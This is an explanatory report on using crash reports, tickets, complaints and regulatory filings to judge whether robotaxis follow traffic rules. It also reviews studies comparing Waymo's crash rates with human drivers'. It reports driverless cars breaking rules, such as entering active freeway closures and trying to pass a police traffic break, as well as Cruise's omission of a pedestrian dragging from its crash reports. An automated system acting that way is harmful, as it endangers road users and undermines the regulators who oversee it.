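# Using robotaxi crash, ticket and complaint records to judge how well driverless cars follow the rules

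## Robotaxis, traffic rules and the records they leave

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, replaces the driver. Engineers classify this as Level 4 automation, which means the system needs no human ready to take over while it is within its limits of place and weather. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of robotaxi crashes, uses the term "driverless operation" for all driving with no human driver in the vehicle, with or without passengers, because robotaxis drive many miles empty.

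Robotaxis drive on public streets under written traffic law, and their driving generates public records: crash reports, parking tickets, police notices, complaints, investigations and recalls. Regulators, researchers and journalists use these records to judge how well the cars follow the rules. But a violation appears in them only if someone noticed it, wrote it down and published it. Anyone monitoring other autonomous AI systems after release faces much the same problem.

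Three operators account for most of the US robotaxi service in late 2026. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and, by its own count, 13 operating areas in November (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). In California alone, its cars drove 33.3 million miles and completed 4.08 million rides between July and September, according to state Public Utilities Commission filings analysed by Hubbard (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

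Tesla announced in early December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this total includes miles with a human supervisor. A crowd-sourced tracker put Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo drives about seven times as far as Tesla each week.

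Amazon's Zoox builds a vehicle with no steering wheel. In late July 2026 it became the first company to win federal approval for paid rides in a robotaxi without human controls (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026). The approval covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas (Inland News Today, *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). Older records contain many entries for Cruise, a General Motors company that lost its California permits after a serious collision in October 2023 and later closed its robotaxi service.

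The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety in the United States, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) issues and can suspend permits for driverless cars in that state.

### What following the rules means

A driver has to follow instructions from several sources, some of which override others. In California, the permanent rules come from the state Vehicle Code and local ordinances. Under *Vehicle Code section 21461*, a driver breaks the law by disobeying a sign or signal that the federal manual on traffic control devices classes as regulatory, or any device that a public body or official has lawfully put up. According to the law firm Shouse Law, this includes temporary signs and work-zone signals. Drivers must therefore obey a closure sign that a road crew sets out for one night just as they would a permanent stop sign, although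 no map will show it. Stopping and parking rules have their own chapter of the Code. Breaking one of those rules is a parking offence, while an offence committed while driving, such as running a red light, is a moving violation.

Police officers can override traffic signals. *Vehicle Code section 21462* requires drivers to obey a signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, or unless they must disobey it to avoid a collision or because of another emergency. Local law can widen this power. In one California city, *Chapter 10.08* of the municipal code allows police at a fire or other emergency to direct traffic as conditions require, "notwithstanding the provisions of the traffic laws".

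When an officer waves traffic through a red light, a car that waits is breaking the rules and one that goes is following them, but someone who saw only a recording of the signal would conclude the opposite. As of January 2025, the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* contained a similar exception. It required the people who supervise test vehicles to obey the Vehicle Code and local rules "except when necessary for the safety" of occupants or other road users. A breach of the letter of a rule can be called a violation only after someone has ruled out such exceptions, and a bare record rarely has enough detail to do that.

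Driverless cars must follow temporary traffic restrictions as well as permanent signs. Potter describes two examples from November 2026 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. To comply, the cars needed to recognise the closure and the officers' intention, which they could not have done from permanent signs alone.

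### Violation, fault and crash

Public argument about robotaxis often confuses breaking a rule, causing a crash and being in a crash. A violation is a breach of a rule that applied at that moment, regardless of the outcome. A car causes a crash when its behaviour is the main reason for it. Crash involvement means only that the car was one of the parties in the crash.

Any of these can occur without the others. According to Waymo, the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injury, so it was a breach without a crash. If a driver rear-ends a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the robotaxi has been in a crash without causing it or breaking a rule. A robotaxi can also cause a crash without clearly breaking a rule. NHTSA once investigated Cruise over complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason and that other vehicles then ran into them. In such a collision, the robotaxi may well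 be the cause even though the other vehicle hit it, and whether the robotaxi broke a traffic rule is debatable.

When Teoh and colleagues classify crashes, they record whether the robotaxi was the striking vehicle, which is a physical fact, separately from whether it was the primary contributor, which is a judgement. Neither label shows whether the car broke a rule. To find violations, a researcher has to read the account of each crash, and those accounts leave out violations that didn't lead to a crash.

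### From violation to public record

For one rule, one fleet and one period, the number of records to expect is the product of five factors:

*expected records = miles driven × occasions per mile × violation rate × detection rate × recorded share*

or, in symbols, R = M × k × v × d × p.

- M is the number of miles the fleet drove. US operators have no national duty to report it. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and Teoh and colleagues found that other companies release very limited figures or none.
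- k is the number of times per mile that the rule applies. A freeway mile has no traffic lights, and a rule about school buses matters only when a bus is there. M × k is the fleet's exposure: its total number of chances to break the rule.
- v is the violation rate, the share of those occasions on which the car breaks the rule. It is the only one of the five that measures compliance.
- d is the detection rate, the share of violations that someone or something notices.
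- p is the share of detected violations that somebody then records and publishes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two fleets each drive 10 million miles and meet a red light every two miles, or 5 million red lights each. Fleet A runs one in 10,000, or 500. Witnesses notice 10% of these violations, and 40% of those noticed reach a public record, so the recorded count is 20. Fleet B runs one in 2,500, or 2,000, but it works mostly late at night and witnesses notice only 2.5%. With the same 40% recorded, its count is also 20, even though it runs red lights four times as often as A. If B had committed those 2,000 violations in half the miles, its violation rate would be eight times A's.

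Rearranging the formula gives v = R / (M × k × d × p), so uncertainty about detection makes the violation rate uncertain too. If a fleet has 20 records from 5 million occasions, and the combined share d × p could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the violation rate could be anywhere between one in 250 and one in 25,000. Chance adds less uncertainty, since a fleet with an expected count of 20 will quite often log 15 or 25.

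Comparing violation rates can be easier than estimating absolute ones. If two fleets drive the same streets at the same hours, around the same police and residents, d and p may be similar enough to cancel out, and the ratio of records per occasion then approximates the ratio of violation rates. This similarity is less likely when robotaxis are compared with human drivers, because a robotaxi carries visible sensors and often a company name on its side, so a witness can recognise it and knows whom to blame.

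Detection also varies with place and time. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper, quotes a 2023 letter from San Francisco's transportation authority about emergency calls over stalled robotaxis. The authority thought the calls captured only a fraction of the stops, because most reports came late at night, when few people were out to notice, and because many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

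The choice of exposure measure, such as miles or rides, can change the direction of a trend. Hubbard's figures show Waymo's California mileage rising 18% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third while rides fell 3%, with nearly half of the miles carrying no rider. If complaints about illegal stops to pick up or drop off passengers had stayed level, they would have fallen by about 15% per mile but risen by about 3% per ride. Rides are the better measure for a rule that applies mainly at the kerb, while miles or minutes make more sense for a speed limit, which applies continuously.

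The formula has no term for false records. A witness can misread a lawful manoeuvre, and an officer can be mistaken, so some records describe violations that never happened. The factors in the formula can also change over time. California police have had a form for reporting a driverless car's alleged violations only since 1 July 2026, so such reports could rise after that date because of the new form, even if the driving stayed the same.

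### The kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | What triggers it | Is exposure known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report | The operator | A crash that meets the reporting threshold, with the ADS in use at or shortly before impact | Partly: Waymo publishes miles, other operators little |
| Parking ticket | A parking or police officer | An officer finds a car stopped or parked illegally | Rarely: public mileage does not count stops |
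| Police notice | A police officer | An officer observes an alleged traffic violation | Partly: California collects miles, not occasions |
| Complaint or city log | A resident, emergency dispatcher or city worker | Someone notices a problem and takes the trouble to report it | Rarely, especially for a single neighbourhood |
| Investigation or recall | The regulator opens an investigation; the operator files the recall report | A serious event, or a pattern that suggests a defect | Partly: fleet size more often than occasions |
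| Direct measurement | A researcher or the operator | The observer counts every occasion in a sample, including those on which the car complies | Yes, for the sample |

Operators write their own crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, and under California's rules. These reports are unusual in that a collision triggers them, so a violation can appear in one only if it leads to a collision. For crash reports, d is in effect the share of violations that lead to a reportable crash. That share is likely to be small and to differ greatly between rules. For example, driving the wrong way down a busy street leads to a collision far more often than stopping in a bus lane does.

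Records of police notices also depend on the operator. A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) the officer addresses the notice to the company, which must forward it to the DMV. According to the Assembly paper, the police don't have to send the DMV a copy themselves. The recorded share p therefore depends partly on the company being judged, although the DMV can suspend the permit of a company that fails to forward a notice.

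California is also giving regulators better data on how far driverless cars travel. Its April 2026 regulations require permit holders to report total miles travelled. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying to deploy driverless cars must submit its test mileage and copies of its federal collision reports, so the DMV receives both the number of collisions and the mileage needed to calculate a rate. But residents cannot compare a neighbourhood's complaints with the amount of robotaxi traffic there because, as Hubbard notes, the number of trips in each census tract is redacted in the Utilities Commission's data.

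Adding counts from different kinds of record does not give the number of events, because one event can produce several records. A video of the Interstate 280 encounter circulated widely before the DMV's order restricting Waymo's freeway driving became public, and the order cited both that encounter and the Route 101 closure. Someone adding up videos, incidents and regulatory actions could count the Interstate 280 encounter three times.

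## Crash reports: what must be filed and what goes missing

Crash reports are the most detailed public record of how robotaxis drive, but the operators write them. Anyone using them to judge compliance has to know which crashes a company must report and how far to trust its accounts.

### California's Form OL 316

Since September 2014, companies testing autonomous vehicles on California's public roads have had to tell the DMV about any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. They must file the report within ten days, on form OL 316. The rule sets no minimum amount of damage, so even a scraped bumper must be reported.

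The company enters the time and place, the vehicles, the injuries, the damage and whether the car was driving itself. It ticks boxes for the weather, the light, the road surface and what each vehicle was doing before the crash, and writes a short narrative. Recent versions of the form also have a box for any Vehicle Code sections violated and any citations issued. Few crash records have a place for traffic violations, but the company fills in this box itself and has little incentive to accuse its own car, so an empty box is weak evidence that the car obeyed the rules.

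California's April 2026 regulations now require companies applying to deploy driverless cars to include their federal collision reports. Those reports cannot replace California's own crash form, which covers damage of any amount, because companies no longer have to report some minor crashes to NHTSA. Besides mileage, companies must report hard braking and immobilised cars, even when there is no crash.

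### The federal Standing General Order

NHTSA's order applies only to companies that the agency has named and served with a copy, 106 of them in May 2026. Besides robotaxi operators, they include makers of Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but needs a human driver to watch the road. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a robotaxi operator goes through these steps:

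1. The operator learns of a possible crash. It may hear of it from the car's own data, a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, and its duty to report begins even if it has not verified the facts.
2. It checks whether the event was a crash, meaning a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi that touched nothing is still involved if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision.
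3. It checks whether the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended.
4. It files a report within five calendar days if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, if any vehicle in the crash struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user", if an air bag deployed, or if a vehicle needed towing.
5. For a less serious crash, it files by the 15th of the following month if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that figure it files only if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.
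6. If it later learns something materially new about a crash in the five-day group, it updates certain fields of the report by the 15th of the next month.

A driverless car will almost always meet the 30-second test. The test matters more for cars with a human supervisor, who may take over moments before the impact. Without the window, a company could treat the human as the driver in such a crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the programme, NHTSA justifies the length of the window as allowing for handover time and for confusion over who is in control.

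A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The public files give the company's name, the car's make and model, the month of the crash, the type of road and what the car collided with. They also cover the car's movement before the crash, any police investigation, and whether the car was within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the company intends it to drive, and they include a free-text narrative. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* data page describes no field for traffic violations or citations. The police field comes closest, but police also investigate crashes in which the robotaxi did nothing wrong. If a robotaxi ran a red light before a collision, a reader of the federal file will usually find out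 only if the operator wrote so in the narrative.

The operator can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, along with the software version and the answer about the operational design domain. Once the operator has properly filed a request, NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel rules on the claim. NHTSA itself removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number, which protects privacy but makes it harder to match a federal report to a police report or a ticket.

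### Why the count changes in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. It replaced NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which had applied since 15 May 2023. NHTSA explains the main changes in its 2026 justification for the programme, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

| Matter | Before 16 June 2025 | From 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
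| Death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days; a vulnerable road user counts only if struck |
| Air bag or tow-away alone, ADS car | Report within five days | Same |
| Other ADS crashes | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the ADS car was alone or did the striking |
| Two companies responsible for one crash | Both report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |
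| Later information | Update for anything material | Update only for nine named fields |
| A month with no crashes | File a report confirming this | File nothing |

The change in the third row removes the most crashes of interest here. NHTSA designed the new limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS car and did little damage. The robotaxi had probably broken no rule in most of those crashes, so removing them makes the relevant ones easier to find. But the limits can also remove crashes in which the robotaxi had stopped illegally in a traffic lane. NHTSA accepts that automated driving can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but it relies on the more severe cases to reveal such problems, which leaves out much of the evidence on whether robotaxis follow rules about where they may stop.

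The amendment also makes a simple before-and-after count misleading. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a month both before and after the change. Before it, two companies both report the same ten crashes, so the file has 110 entries. Afterwards, the duplicates disappear and 25 low-damage crashes fall below the new threshold, leaving 75 entries, a 32% drop even though the driving hasn't changed.

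NHTSA keeps the older reports in a separate archive. Its charts used to classify crashes by the system fitted to the car, and now classify them by the system engaged before the crash. An analyst could try to build a continuous series by applying the new criteria to the old reports, but companies did not write those reports with a $1,000 test in mind, and the analyst would often have to guess the cost of the damage from the narrative. Serious crashes offer a better basis, though the resulting series would leave out minor ones. For ADS cars, the triggers for deaths, hospital treatment, air bags and towing stayed the same, so an analyst can compare those crashes between the old and new reports after removing duplicates.

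### What Cruise left out

A company can also meet the deadline but leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

A human driver struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car's detection system did not detect her underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

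The next morning Cruise employees briefed NHTSA by video call. They did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report, which also omitted the dragging even though the form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. The ten-day report on 11 October omitted it too. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement with the company, the first report to describe the car's second movement was that of 3 November.

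According to Cruise's published summary of an investigation by a law firm it had hired, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October, including some of those who gave the briefings. They had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm criticised this as a "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators and found that Cruise had been fixated on shifting blame to the human driver who hit the woman first.

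Regulators learned about the second movement from evidence other than the crash report. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, before it filed the one-day report, and the agency said in a statement quoted by SFist (2024) that it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested. The California DMV heard about the movement from another government agency. According to the DMV's suspension order, held in the files of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023), Cruise had neither disclosed the movement nor shown the DMV footage of it. The DMV asked for the video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

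The financial penalties came more slowly:

- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept two years of closer supervision.
- In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.
- It paid $112,500 in a settlement with the Public Utilities Commission over allegations of a cover-up, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

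Together these come to about $2.1 million, a small sum beside the loss of the permits.

The case shows that a regulator can catch a false narrative, but the circumstances were unusual. The injuries were severe, several agencies were asking questions, and a video contradicted the written account. Nobody is likely to request video of a low-speed scrape. When Cruise reviewed its other federal reports, it found four more that needed further details about the crash or its ADS's role. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injury, and Cruise corrected them only after it came under investigation. Four is a small number, but Cruise itself decided which reports to amend, so others may also have been incomplete.

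NHTSA also used the settlement to collect information that its crash form lacks. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report known material traffic violations by cars with the ADS engaged, whether the violations were cited or only observed. It also had to report separately the miles its vehicles drove in each zip code. NHTSA could have used these reports to compare violations, including those that did not lead to a crash, with distance driven. But the settlement did not provide for publishing the reports, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. No other operator has a comparable duty under the Standing General Order.

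### Tesla's late and redacted reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query to check whether Tesla was meeting its legal duties, after finding that the company had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The order required most of them within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla told the agency that the delay came from a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Its robotaxi service had opened only that June, so the late reports must have concerned mainly privately owned cars with a human at the wheel. Late reports of robotaxi crashes would likewise make the most recent months look safer than they were.

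Tesla also had the narratives describing its robotaxi crashes redacted as confidential business information in the files that NHTSA released during 2025, while Waymo left its own public. When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use the withheld details to work out how well each version of its hardware and software performed.

That argument is reasonable for a software version number but much weaker for a sentence about who had a green light, which any bystander could have seen. NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the specific words they consider confidential and to keep their claims narrow. When a whole narrative is missing, the remaining fields can still show that a car was turning left and hit another vehicle, but not which of the two had the right of way, so the report is almost useless for judging compliance.

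### The 2026 dispute over renewal

The reporting programme nearly ended before the third amendment. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) cites a late-2024 Reuters report that one of the incoming president's transition teams had recommended scrapping it. NHTSA kept the programme but eased its requirements, and had to defend that choice in 2026.

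The order runs for three years from April 2025. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information, and without it companies don't have to respond. NHTSA's previous approval ran for three years from March 2023. The agency asked for comments on a renewal in March 2026 and received fourteen, most of them in favour of continuing. In May it announced that it would send the request to the budget office and keep the order unchanged.

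Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, supported the renewal but argued that the order lets companies avoid learning about crashes. A company must report a crash only once it has received notice of it, so one that does not collect crash data from its cars may have nothing to report. The organisation cited fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not designed the programme to send crash data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to make companies find and report their vehicles' crashes if they have the technical means to monitor those vehicles.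 It also said that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source and in any form. This does not address the objection, which was that companies could choose not to collect the information. The gap matters less for robotaxis than the Ford case might suggest, because a robotaxi operator runs its own fleet and normally receives detailed data from each car, whereas Ford's customers own theirs. NHTSA warns on its data page that a company with better data may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. A comparison between robotaxis and privately owned Level 2 cars could therefore make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

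NHTSA begins its case for lighter reporting with the order's purpose, which is to give early warning of safety defects. The old one-day rule required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. Some commenters had argued that the one-day deadline made inaccurate reports more likely. But haste does not explain the Cruise omission, because the company left out the dragging again in its ten-day report.

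The agency also cites the burden on companies, but for an industry of this size, cost is a weak reason to leave out minor crashes. By NHTSA's own figures, a report takes two hours and costs about $250 in staff time, and all ADS crash reporting comes to roughly $1.4 million a year across 67 companies. It estimates that the whole programme, including Level 2, now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. NHTSA's better argument is that its attention is limited and, after reading thousands of reports, it found that minor collisions seldom gave it anything to act on. That is a sound reason for an agency looking for defects, but a researcher measuring how often cars break rules needs the minor cases too.

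NHTSA turned down several changes that would have made the reports more useful for that purpose. Commenters asked for fleet mileage, near misses, traffic-signal timing and independent verification. NHTSA answered that the order is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies, and that the agency can request mileage or signal data when it investigates a particular crash. It said that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it already checks police reports, news coverage and complaints for crashes that companies failed to report. These checks can find an unreported crash, but they are less likely to expose a misleading account of a reported one.

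NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. If it publishes a proposal, people may be able to comment again on what the reports should cover.

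## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Comparing the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers is difficult because robotaxi operators have had to report minor collisions that most drivers would never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues tried to remove that difference in their July 2026 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

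### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The researchers started with 1,692 records that companies had filed under the Standing General Order for crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They dropped two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

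The three authors compared the robotaxis with human drivers using police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years. To make the robotaxi crashes comparable, they read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The sensor condition matters because a light bump can break a costly sensor and disable the car, so the repair bill and tow truck make the crash look more serious than it was. The authors counted every crash in which an air bag deployed. They generally left out a crash if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any remaining disputes.

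Of the 736 crashes, 80 were classified as police-reportable, 79 as "maybe" and 577 as not reportable. To be cautious, the analysis includes the "maybe" cases, for a total of 159 crashes, or 22%. Waymo had 89 of these, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and other companies 10. The rate calculation covers only Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. It uses 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes, since the other 25 involved supervised driving.

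As a check, the authors recorded whether each report mentioned police involvement. It did in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, so their judgements were at least consistent. They also concluded that their count was probably too high, because many of the crashes they included had no recorded police involvement. But 16% of the large "no" group is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement across all three groups to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. Police may take an interest in a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi, so this does not prove an undercount, but it weakens the claim that the count was probably too high.

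### The result for Waymo

The study covers only surface streets, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period. The rates count vehicles involved in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total.

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 900,509 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles
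- Ratio: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% lower

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes. At the human rate, they would have had about 203 over the same mileage. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.25 to 0.40, which corresponds to a rate 60% to 75% lower. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes, since chance has little effect on the human count of 900,000. The interval does not account for mistakes in judging the narratives or estimating the mileage.

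| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Crashes expected at human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 131 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 38 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 21 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 2 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 203 | 68% lower |

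The expected crashes for the four cities add up to 192, not 203, because Waymo and human drivers divide their miles differently among the cities. Using 192 would make Waymo's crash rate 67% lower than the human rate, so the mix of cities hardly affects the overall result.

The differences between cities are much less reliable. Waymo had two crashes in Austin, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate, which is too few to support a conclusion. In San Francisco, the human figures cover a wider region that includes Oakland, while Waymo stayed roughly within the city. The official estimate of human mileage there rose by 29% in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate in the year when Waymo did most of its driving. In Phoenix the estimate fell by 18%, which raised the human rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, though their checks found no substantive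 effect on the conclusions. Arizona's damage threshold for reporting a crash is $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human count in Phoenix probably includes more minor crashes.

The overall result depends heavily on leaving out minor crashes. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes among the 736. Counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 "yes" cases would give 0.5, or 88% below it. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 139 of its 308 "no" cases, or 45%, had been wrongly rejected. An error that large is hard to believe because only 16% of all the "no" cases mentioned the police.

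### Why zero deaths proved little

None of the 736 crashes was fatal. Human drivers in the comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's 49.957 million miles. If fatal crashes occur independently, a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none (e^−1.1 ≈ 0.33). A fleet with 2.7 times the human rate would still have had a 5% chance.

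*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo has since been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and directly caused neither. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this gave Waymo a higher death rate than average American drivers, who cover around 80 million miles per death.

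That comparison is unfair to Waymo. A death in a collision between two human drivers is divided by the miles of both cars in the national rate, whereas a death in a collision between a Waymo and a human driver is divided by only Waymo's miles in Waymo's rate. Waymo's safety data page gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. If we count involvement in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, the IIHS rate implies that humans would be in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two.

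Two crashes are too few to support either conclusion. Raifman agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough, and Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a clear comparison would require about 2 billion miles. Waymo also accepts that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

### Waymo's own crash studies

In 2025 Kusano and colleagues published Waymo's comparison with human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted crashes by outcomes that both robotaxi reports and police records identify, such as an injury or an air bag deployment. They raised the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% are not reported to the police, and gave more weight to human crash rates in the areas where Waymo drove most. They also split the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026)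 reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That paper compares the mix of crash types without using mileage and finds a similar pattern.

Waymo now updates the comparison on its safety data page. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human benchmark of 3.77. It also reports an 82% lower rate of crashes in which any vehicle's air bag deployed, and a 95% lower rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death. Only the injury benchmark includes the allowance for unreported crashes. Without that allowance, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

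The choice of human benchmark matters more. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city in Waymo's figures, at 90%, but the smallest reduction in police-reportable crashes among the three cities with larger samples in the IIHS study. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes there is 6.71 per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that IIHS calculated. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on dense city streets instead of across the whole region. Against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be lower, but by 47% instead of 90%.

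### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Other people file these claims for damage or injury, so they come closer to measuring responsibility than a count of all crashes does. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims per mile than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, who have lower claim rates, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

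Waymo (2024) called this "robust evidence" that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. The claim rates show that Waymo faces fewer claims per mile than human drivers, but by themselves they do not show what share of its collisions it was responsible for.

### Objections and replies

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that IIHS discarded most of its robotaxi data and compared only 89 crashes with millions of human ones. The discarded crashes were mostly ones that human drivers would not have reported, so including them would have made the comparison less fair. The imbalance in numbers doesn't matter much either, since 64 crashes are enough to distinguish a rate of 1.28 from one of 4.06. A better objection is that the method relies on judgement. IIHS worked from the operators' own narratives, nearly all with some redactions,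 and had no matching human narratives on which to test its standard.

Empty cars complicate comparisons of injury rates, because nobody inside them can be hurt. Koopman told Zipper he would expect robotaxis to cause a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. He assumes a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, an average of 0.5 occupants, while an ordinary taxi averages 1.5, including the driver. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those 31, 6 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard.

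This helps to explain why Waymo's injury rate in the study was 81% below the human rate, but it can't account for most of the gap. If the empty cars had the same share of such outcomes as the occupied ones, the total would rise from 21 to about 29. Raising Waymo's injury rate in proportion would still leave it about 74% below the human rate. Waymo also says that its figures include people injured outside its cars, and that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

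Empty driving could also add to traffic, and so to crashes. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. At the IIHS ratio of 0.32, however, crashes would rise only if Waymo drove more than three miles for each human mile it replaced.

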